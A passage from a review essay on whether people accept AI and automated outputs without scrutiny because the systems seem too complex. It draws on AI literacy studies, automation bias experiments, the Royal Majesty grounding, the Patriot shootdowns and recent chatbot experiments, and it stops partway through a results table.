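In Study 4, people who gave ten more right answers on the literacy test rated their preference for AI about one point lower, on average, on a seven-point scale, which is a fairly large difference. In Study 5, they rated it only 0.4 points lower. Literacy accounted for about 10% of the variation in people's preference for AI in Study 4 and about 0.5% in Study 5.

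Tully and colleagues think the cause is that AI seems magical to people who know little about it, and they cite Clarke's third law, from his 1968 letter in *Science*. They reason that someone who knows little about AI sees it tell a joke, assumes that this takes a sense of humour, and is amazed that a machine has one. Someone who knows more is less impressed, because they recognise that the program is matching patterns.

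In Study 4, they tested this by asking people how much they agreed with seven statements, including that AI seems magical, that it "seems like wizardry", that it seems to conjure answers out of thin air, and that seeing how it works would be like watching a magic show. Each additional right answer on the literacy test was associated with a score 0.09 points lower on the seven-point magic scale. In Study 5, the difference was 0.13 points. People in that study who knew less also reported more awe, agreeing more with statements such as that thinking about AI gave them goosebumps.

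But the people in Study 5 who knew less about AI also thought it was less capable and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. Tully and colleagues conclude that these people are drawn to AI in spite of their doubts and fears. This kind of awe doesn't fit easily with a theory of surrender. P22 trusted the AI because it seemed to know more than the team did, whereas people in Study 5 who knew less about AI tended to find it more wonderful but rate its abilities lower.

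Study 7 tested what happens when a task does not seem to need human qualities. One group considered tasks that do seem to need them, such as writing an opinionated editorial or inventing a recipe that represents a cultural heritage. The other considered related tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources or scaling up a recipe for about five people to feed about a hundred. People who knew less were again keener on AI for the first kind of task, but people who knew more were keener on it for the second. If ignorance made people trust machines in general, it should have raised their interest in AI for both kinds of task.

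### Whether magic explains the link

Tully and colleagues used mediation analysis to test how much a sense of magic explains the link between literacy and wanting AI. They estimated how strongly literacy predicts the sense of magic, then how strongly the sense of magic predicts wanting AI among people with the same literacy, and multiplied the two. In Study 4, this indirect path was between −0.03 and −0.01, compared with a total link of −0.10, so the sense of magic accounted for roughly a tenth to a third of the link. In Study 5, the indirect path went through both magic and awe and was between −0.05 and −0.02, large enough to account for all of that study's much smaller link.

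Mediation analysis cannot show what causes what. People who already like AI for some other reason may be more willing to call it magical. The researchers acknowledge that they measured literacy without changing it, and they recommend studies of whether teaching people about AI affects their interest in it.

They tried once to change how magical AI seemed, in an experiment reported in an appendix. They asked 1,032 Americans how likely they would be to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. Half first read a description of AI music as enchanting and awe-inducing, and half read that it was practical and efficient. If magic were the cause, literacy should have mattered more after the first description. The difference was in that direction, but chance could easily have produced it. The magical description also didn't make people more willing to use AI on average, although efficiency might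 have attracted them just as much. Reading one paragraph may not change how people see AI, so this is only mild evidence against the theory.

The reversal in Study 7 is better evidence for this explanation, but there is a simpler one. People who scored three points below average on the test preferred AI for the second kind of task over the first by about 0.6 points. For people who scored three points above average, the gap was about 1.7. Perhaps people who know less about AI are worse at telling which tasks suit it, and so rate them all more similarly. That would make them look keen on AI editorials and unenthusiastic about AI fact-checking even if they don't see AI as magical.

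Careless answers could have a similar effect. Someone who clicks at random through the 25-question test will average 7.5 right answers and look illiterate. On a seven-point scale, they will average 4. That will make them look like an ignorant enthusiast if careful people mostly prefer a human and average 3, or an ignorant sceptic if careful people mostly prefer AI and average 5. Carelessness was common in Study 2, where 42% of the students failed a question designed to catch people who were not reading.

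Carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. The link in Study 2 remained significant when Tully and colleagues left out the students who failed, and in most of the other studies they removed inattentive people at the start. Study 3 also included a general knowledge test, on which careless people would have done badly too. Controlling for those scores and several other traits did not weaken the link between AI literacy and use.

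A reanalysis of Study 3 raises further doubt about whether its finding applies to chatbots. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, confirmed from the public data that people who knew less about AI reported using more of it. But the original study had averaged use across five kinds of tool, from image generators to meditation apps, only one of which was a writing assistant like ChatGPT. For the other four, the estimated chance of never having used a given tool rose from 50% among people with very low AI literacy to 82% among those with very high literacy. For writing assistants it rose only from 27% to 35%, and the link was not statistically significant.

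When Inouzhe Valdes switched to the statistical controls that Tully and colleagues had used, the link for writing assistants became significant, so it may be real but small. Inouzhe Valdes also decided to split up the tools after the data were public, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. Even so, the evidence is weakest for the kind of AI that most writers on surrender have in mind. Careless answers would also produce roughly this pattern, because most people had never used the other four tools, and anyone clicking at random would appear to use them unusually often.

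Even if all seven studies are right, they measured whether people wanted or used AI, not whether they accepted its mistakes. A person can happily let AI invent a recipe and still notice a mistake in it. Many of the tasks, such as telling a funny story or recommending what to do on a date, have no wrong answers to accept. Study 2 came closest to measuring surrender. Its scale ran from not using the chatbot to handing in its work unread and unchanged, and the second-highest step was fact-checking the work first. However, the students only said what they would do, and the averages don't show how many chose the top of the scale. To find out whether people in awe of AI accept more of its errors, a researcher has to give them wrong answers and see how they respond, as some have done with chatbots.

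### Belief in AI and in astrology

If people regard AI as a kind of magic, those who believe in other kinds of magic should be more inclined to believe what AI tells them. In 2024 Eunhae Lee and colleagues tested this in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, a study of 238 people. They gave participants invented predictions about their behaviour and said they came from AI, astrology or personality psychology. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, and people with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the AI predictions as more valid and useful.

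Belief in these AI predictions is closer to uncritical acceptance than anything in Tully's studies, because the predictions were made up and nobody had a good reason to believe them. It also fits John Danaher's forecast of a new era of superstition about technology. But people who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe those from personality psychology, which is not magic, so some people may just be inclined to believe whatever anyone tells them about themselves. The researchers found no evidence that people who think more analytically were less likely to believe the AI, which counts somewhat against the idea that believers have stopped thinking.

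### Conditions that favour trust or distrust

Much of the disagreement comes from studies measuring different things. Tully and colleagues measured what people know about AI, while Yeomans and Cadario asked people how well they felt they understood it. Someone can know almost nothing about how a chatbot works and not feel confused. Epistemic surrender depends on feeling confused, since it means giving up because a system seems too complex. None of the studies that measured this feeling found that it made people more trusting. People who felt confused were either less willing to use the algorithm or, in the forecasting experiment, about as willing as anyone else.

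Trust also depends heavily on the kind of task. Inouzhe Valdes reviews earlier research which found that people's acceptance of an algorithm depends on whether the task seems to call for data or feeling, and that patients resist medical AI because they think it will overlook what is unique about them. In Tully's Study 6, people were more open to AI for tasks they considered objective, regardless of their literacy. People are therefore initially more inclined to trust a system they don't understand if it does sums, as Horizon did, than if it chooses a romantic partner.

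Distrust also falls when people have some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), a follow-up to the original experiments on aversion, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Adjusting a forecast by a few points doesn't teach them how the algorithm works. Being able to edit every word a chatbot writes may likewise make its users comfortable with it, even if they never find a mistake.

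Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. Surrender could explain the difference, since laypeople have more reason to feel outclassed, but so could sensible deference, since the advice was worth following.

Nearly all of these experiments measured whether people would choose an algorithm, but distrust protects people only if they are free to refuse the algorithm. Dietvorst's volunteers could reject the model and risk losing only a few dollars. The students in Victoria had to finish a project with unfamiliar tools, so a student could distrust the AI's code and still hand it in, as P22's team did, hoping it worked.

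## What accidents and experiments with automation show

Ships' officers, pilots and soldiers often have as little choice about using a machine as the Victoria students had. Researchers studied how these people oversee automation long before chatbots existed, because missed errors can wreck ships and kill people. Their findings help test whether complexity itself makes people stop checking. If people also fail to check simple devices they understand, something other than complexity can cause the failure. The main possible causes are a good track record, competing work and displays that hide the problem.

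### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they still leave operators the tasks they can't automate, which usually include watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

Monitoring is hard even when the equipment is simple. The psychologist Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

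Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An operator who has spent months watching may overcorrect, and then have trouble telling whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings on the dials. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Bainbridge's point about checking a computer's decisions comes closest to epistemic surrender. A company installs a computer because it weighs more factors than the operator can, and faster, and then asks the operator to make sure it is right. The operator cannot redo the work in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgment was too poor for the job, it isn't clear which answer to accept when the two disagree. Bainbridge called checking the computer an impossible task. She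 thought people could check the details only if the computer used methods, and worked at a speed, that they could follow, even if that made it less efficient.

Bainbridge supported these points more with reasoning than with data. She also knew that operators do not always defer to automation. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night or the operators switched the process to manual.

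Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named these reactions in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They defined use as choosing to switch automation on or off, misuse as relying on it too much, and disuse as neglecting it, often because of false alarms. They added abuse, which is automating a job without regard for the people who will have to work with the result. The night shift's habit was disuse, if the automatic control really was better. Epistemic surrender would usually count as misuse, but so would inattention, because the categories describe what people do and not why. Alberdi (2009) warns that even the term "over-reliance" can mislead organisations about causes, so that they order more training for problems that training cannot fix.

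### Missing errors on a simple display

In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the engine display caught most of the failures. The system was equally complex in every case, so complexity cannot explain the differences.

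In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They focused mostly on using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone.

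Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but said that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. An omission error was missing an event that the aid had not announced, and a commission error was following a wrong instruction.

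Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

| | Number of events | Average right with the aid | Average right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
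| Aid missed the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without an aid could not follow a wrong instruction, so the total credits them with all six of those events.

Awe is a poor explanation for these errors, because the students underestimated the aid. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Checking the aid only meant glancing at another corner of the screen, and anyone can see whether a gauge is in the red. But the students were busy, and the aid was usually right.

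They also did better with the aid overall. They gave about 11 more right responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have had to fail on about a fifth of all events before they did better without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. That is reasonable if the few events an aid misses are the dangerous ones, but in the experiment every event counted equally and there was no risk of a crash.

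### Experience and training

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, and working in a team did not prevent it either. Experts have less reason than beginners to feel that a machine is beyond them, so that feeling is probably not the main cause of missed errors.

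Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring. Some people who followed wrong advice had looked at the readings that contradicted it, apparently without taking them in.

Training may still help a little. In a later experiment by Skitka's team, teaching people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, recommends letting trainees experience a failure before they meet one at work. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, are more sceptical. They apply Bainbridge's idea to the field's own remedies, including training and procedures, and think these can also worsen the problems they are supposed to solve.

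A study of breast X-rays did find that experience made a difference. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

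| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, but the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow the system when it wrongly suggested a more suspicious rating, as one would expect if they felt less able to question the system. But even the very experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong, and that group had only five members. Some of the errors may also have been the radiologists' own, since all three groups made mistakes even when the suggestion was right.

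In a simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation had failed to report.

### Following a robot through smoke

For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot they had just seen fail. The robot led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, but for half of them it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. A few minutes later the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot when it pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the door they had come in by.

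The result seems to contradict Dietvorst's finding that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but his volunteers could take their time, while these had to decide in a smoky corridor. Following the robot was also not obviously a mistake, since it might have been leading them to a closer exit. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed six people to a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Two tried to go in, two stood beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

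The robot got lost on the way to a meeting, so it probably didn't seem too advanced to question. The volunteers may have followed it because they were in a hurry, because the researchers had presented it as a guide, or because they trusted a university not to put them in danger.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a loose cable.

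About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came apart. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed without allowing for wind or current. It chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" to show that it had lost its satellite position. For the next day and a half, the wind and sea pushed the ship slowly west.

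The bridge's main display kept showing the ship on course. The GPS receiver had marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the mark. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. But without a GPS signal, the receiver calculated its position from the same heading and speed readings as the autopilot, so the two positions matched and the alarm stayed silent.

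The crew had plenty of ways to find the error:

- Near the GPS receiver was another that used Loran-C, a system of radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position at the site of the grounding.
- On its 12-mile setting, the radar would have shown Nantucket.
- The depth alarm might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for use in port.
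- Lookouts reported red lights that ships on the correct route do not normally see, and later blue and white water straight ahead.

The officers understood what they needed to. They all testified that they knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant and had seen the letters before. They probably did not know why the position alarm could fail, and the captain understood the automated system no better than they did. But reading the Loran-C did not require knowing how the autopilot worked.

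The officers didn't check because nothing seemed wrong. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the receiver was in a chart room behind the main console, where its brief chirp was hard to hear. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the plots weren't an independent check. Bainbridge's warning about logs applies here, since the officers copied the numbers without noticing the letters beside them.

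When evidence of the error did appear, the officers explained it away. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it was probably a different buoy that marked a wreck. His replacement never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it. NTSB investigators concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

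The investigators blamed over-reliance on automation, but also poor training, badly designed equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* argues that these findings put too much weight on automation and too little on basic seamanship. This criticism makes epistemic surrender an even less likely explanation, because a sailor can set a depth alarm without understanding a computer.

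Complexity helped cause the accident. Two companies had made different assumptions about how a GPS receiver would report a failure, and apparently nobody had tested their products together. Even people who still question a complicated system can therefore miss an error in it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with guided missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three people.

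A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado, and the Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and fired because they thought they were under attack.

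The crew did check, and the check seemed to confirm the error. They could have learned more from headquarters and other units, but their communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they had to relay messages by radio through another battery. They could also have held their fire, at the risk of being killed if the system was right.

The crew knew how to operate Patriot but had little basis for doubting its classification. According to the board, their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on the weapons Iraq had or on spotting false alarms. The board also thought the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad.

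Army policy encouraged crews to trust the Patriot missile system, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that draws on a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said that training emphasised "rote drills". Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

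The Defense Science Board also pointed out that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties in a war with 60 Patriot units. This gave Patriot so many chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft that even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. Crews could have seen the system work well for weeks and still have been unprepared for such an error.

Teaching crews to distrust the machine is not a complete solution. Kahn and colleagues show that the US Navy's training for a similar system, AEGIS, puts more weight on human judgment. In 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

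### Surrender or complacency

The Royal Majesty's officers were clearly complacent about a simple device they could check. They knew what the warning meant and could have found the error by comparing two receivers. Skitka's students could also have checked easily, but their busy screens may explain their errors better than complacency does.

The Tornado shootdown is closer to surrender because the missile crew could not easily judge the classification for themselves. But they had a minute's warning, poor communications and no reply to their electronic query. Those conditions are enough to explain why they fired, and a crew that understood the software perfectly might have done the same. The case resembles Wiener's warning about machines that act faster than people can understand them.

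The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study fit the idea of epistemic surrender best. They had time to look at the images, and they deferred to the system more often than colleagues who had more reason to trust their own judgment. But deferring may have been sensible, because the system had just been right ten times in a row. Like most of the other experiments, the study did not measure whether participants felt unable to challenge the system. Past reliability, workload and poor displays are enough to cause unchecked reliance, but this research cannot rule out that complexity sometimes adds to it.

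### From automation to AI

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of what is happening around them, argues that AI has the same problems and makes some of them worse. She had earlier described an "automation conundrum", in which the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when needed. Wickens compares this to felling trees, since taller trees fall harder.

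Some of what Endsley wrote about the weaknesses of ChatGPT in early 2023 is out of date, but the conundrum still applies because it predicts that people will become worse at monitoring the systems as the systems improve.

She adds several difficulties specific to AI. A system that learns from data has no written rules for its operator to study, and it may change after the operator has got used to it. People also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and then look for evidence that supports it, so their judgment is not an independent check. They may not realise how little they are noticing. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% thought Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, while 45% said it made them more complacent.

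These are good reasons to expect opacity to make monitoring harder. But most of Endsley's evidence comes from older kinds of automation, and she reports no comparison between opaque and transparent systems that are equally reliable.

Kahn and colleagues put less emphasis on opacity. They trace automation bias to users, design and organisations, and conclude that keeping a "human in the loop" cannot prevent every accident. In a 2016 email, Tesla's then president, who presumably understood Autopilot better than most drivers, admitted missing exits because he was busy with calls and messages while it drove. They also count Horizon as a case of automation bias, though that description fits the courts better than the subpostmasters who kept complaining.

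More recent evidence from clinics supports Bainbridge's warning about skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the drop. Any loss of skill would have made the doctors less able to catch the AI's mistakes, even if they were never in awe of it.

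In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, a task similar to the Patriot crews'. Participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was most common among people with a little knowledge, and levelled off among those who knew most. If people surrendered mainly because they didn't understand the technology, those who knew least should have followed the AI most. The participants were members of the public who faced no danger, so soldiers might behave differently.

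## What studies of chatbot users show

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's survey received little more than a verdict on each aircraft. Chatbots, by contrast, answer almost any question in confident prose, and few users could explain how they do it. If complexity makes people stop asking questions, the effect should appear among chatbot users.

### Wrong answers to easy puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School, reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three, recording their predictions and methods in advance. Each participant tried seven short puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which are designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind first.

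In a puzzle of the same type, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. How much is the pen? The answer is 10p. The tempting answer is 20p, but then the notebook would cost £2.20 and the two together £2.40. Anyone can test either answer in a few seconds by adding the two prices. On a call with The Capitol Forum, a news service for investors, published as *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw called the problems "very simple" and said people could verify their answers pretty easily.

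Participants in the AI group had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) next to each puzzle and could use it or ignore it. If someone asked about the puzzle, it gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. It behaved normally on any other subject. The participants did not know that Shaw and Nave had rigged it.

The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. The 121 without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The other 238 had a chatbot and opened the chat for a little over half of their puzzles. Across all their puzzles, whether or not they opened the chat, they got 71.0% right when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Those scores are about 25 points above the group without AI and 14 points below it (the preprint's abstract gives 15). People who asked the chatbot adopted its answer 92.7% of the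 time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those who did not, and confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

Failure to understand the technology probably doesn't explain this, since a participant who has no idea how ChatGPT works can still add £2.20 and 20p. People without a chatbot also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, because they didn't check their own first thoughts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people accept answers without much scrutiny, but not that they do so because they can't understand the system.

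Some participants may still have felt outclassed. Someone who has always been bad at maths might think it pointless to argue with ChatGPT, even about the price of a pen. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, which could be because they felt less outclassed or because they were better at spotting mistakes. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants whether they felt able to challenge the chatbot. They list people's beliefs about their own reasoning as an untested factor that probably matters.

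### Time limits, money and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450, about half earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows how often people who asked the chatbot about a puzzle adopted its answer. The last column shows their over-reliance.

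| Experiment and condition | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2. No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2. 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3. No bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3. Bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle that everyone had to solve without AI. But people under the time limit did not adopt more of the chatbot's wrong answers, and they adopted fewer of its right ones, perhaps because some ran out of time. They also had more to gain from good advice. Those who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right, and only 12.1% when it was wrong.

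Bonuses and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. This fits poorly with the theory of epistemic surrender. A 20-cent bonus does not make a chatbot less complex, yet many people who had been accepting its answers proved able to judge them. People still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

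Because Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, their experiment can't show which one helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately. They gave people 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then let them discuss five with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested how much people still relied on it.

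When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied 67% of the time on a chatbot that had always been right and 21% of the time on one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive in that case. People generally trusted the chatbot at the start and stopped only when they saw it fail, much as Dietvorst's volunteers did with a statistical model.

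These questions were much harder to check than the price of a pen. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so people who believed a false argument may have examined it and found nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Flattery makes people feel clever, so it is unlikely to make them feel outclassed.

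### What following an answer proves

Shaw and Nave pooled the cases in which someone asked the chatbot about a puzzle and got a wrong answer. In 73.2% of these cases the person adopted the answer, which the researchers count as cognitive surrender. In 19.7% the person rejected it and solved the puzzle, which the researchers count as cognitive offloading, and in 7.1% the person rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

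Both labels are questionable. Someone who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle herself has not handed off the task, and one who adopts a wrong answer may have tried to check it and failed.

The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to think of unaided. Suppose that people in the first experiment ask the chatbot about 100 puzzles and it is wrong every time. They adopt about 80 of its answers. Judging by the group without AI, they would have got about 54 of the puzzles wrong on their own. Accuracy fell by 14 points overall, but people opened the chat for only 53% of puzzles, so the drop works out at about 27 extra errors per 100 puzzles with the chat open. The chatbot therefore seems to have caused roughly a third of the 80 errors, and people would probably have made the rest without it. This assumes that people performed as usual on puzzles for which they left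 the chat closed. Some of the people who would have made the same mistake anyway may also have surrendered, but we can't tell from their answers alone.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make a more general version of this criticism in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. In this review, published in June, they examine whether people notice hallucinations, or plausible but false outputs, from chatbots that companies, hospitals or other organisations provide. They distinguish three things that researchers often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may need checking, verification is checking it, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. A customer can doubt a chatbot's account of the refund policy but rely on it anyway because the queue for a human is an hour long. Another can look up the policy, misread it and rely on the chatbot's answer, believing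 it to be correct.

All 18 studies in the main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Researchers have mostly measured reliance, the last step, and inferred the others.

Following a wrong answer may even be reasonable. A Wharton Executive Education (2026) article about the research says that deferring to AI may be "entirely rational" in structured, well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. The puzzles are structured and well-defined, and an unrigged chatbot would probably have beaten the 46% that people scored without one. The rigged chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet the people who had it still got about 51% of their puzzles right, slightly more than the people without one. But as Shaw and Nave point out, they did not know which of its answers to reject.

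Critics can also object to the theory behind the experiments. Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, the reasoning that AI does outside the brain, and say that cognitive surrender happens when its answer replaces a person's own intuition and deliberation. They acknowledge critics of the original division, including Melnikoff and Bargh. In their 2018 article "The Mythical Number Two," Melnikoff and Bargh argued that the features supposed to define each system, such as speed and lack of conscious control, do not reliably go together, which would weaken the basis for adding a third system.

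It also isn't clear what the third system explains. One would expect good advice to raise people's accuracy and bad advice to lower it whenever they listen to an adviser, and Skitka's students did much the same with an aid that read gauges. On the Capitol Forum call, Nave said of the rise that "you would expect that no matter what people do", and he emphasized the fall and the extra confidence. But Shaw and Nave had no group that got the same answers from a person or a printed sheet, so they cannot show that either effect is specific to AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also did not test whether the chatbot's humanlike manner was responsible.

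Jones and colleagues found that people relied on chatbots 83% of the time and on other participants 65% of the time. Conversations with a chatbot also persuaded people more than a bare statement of its answer. This is some evidence that chatbots have a special influence, but they may simply argue better than the student participants.

People also do not always adopt the correct answers a chatbot can give. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. When the researchers tested the AI models alone, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified them in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. If they had all accepted the models' answers without question, they should have done far better,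 unless they described the symptoms too poorly for the models to identify the conditions.

### Losing "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right, but not whether they declined to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, from July 2026, reports five experiments that measured whether people declined. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked details that few people would have written about online, and the chatbot they used got almost all of them wrong. Participants could always leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

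In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the chatbot declined 6%. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with recorded answers. This time the two groups declined 44% and 3% of the questions.

The other three experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared whether or not people asked for it.

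| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
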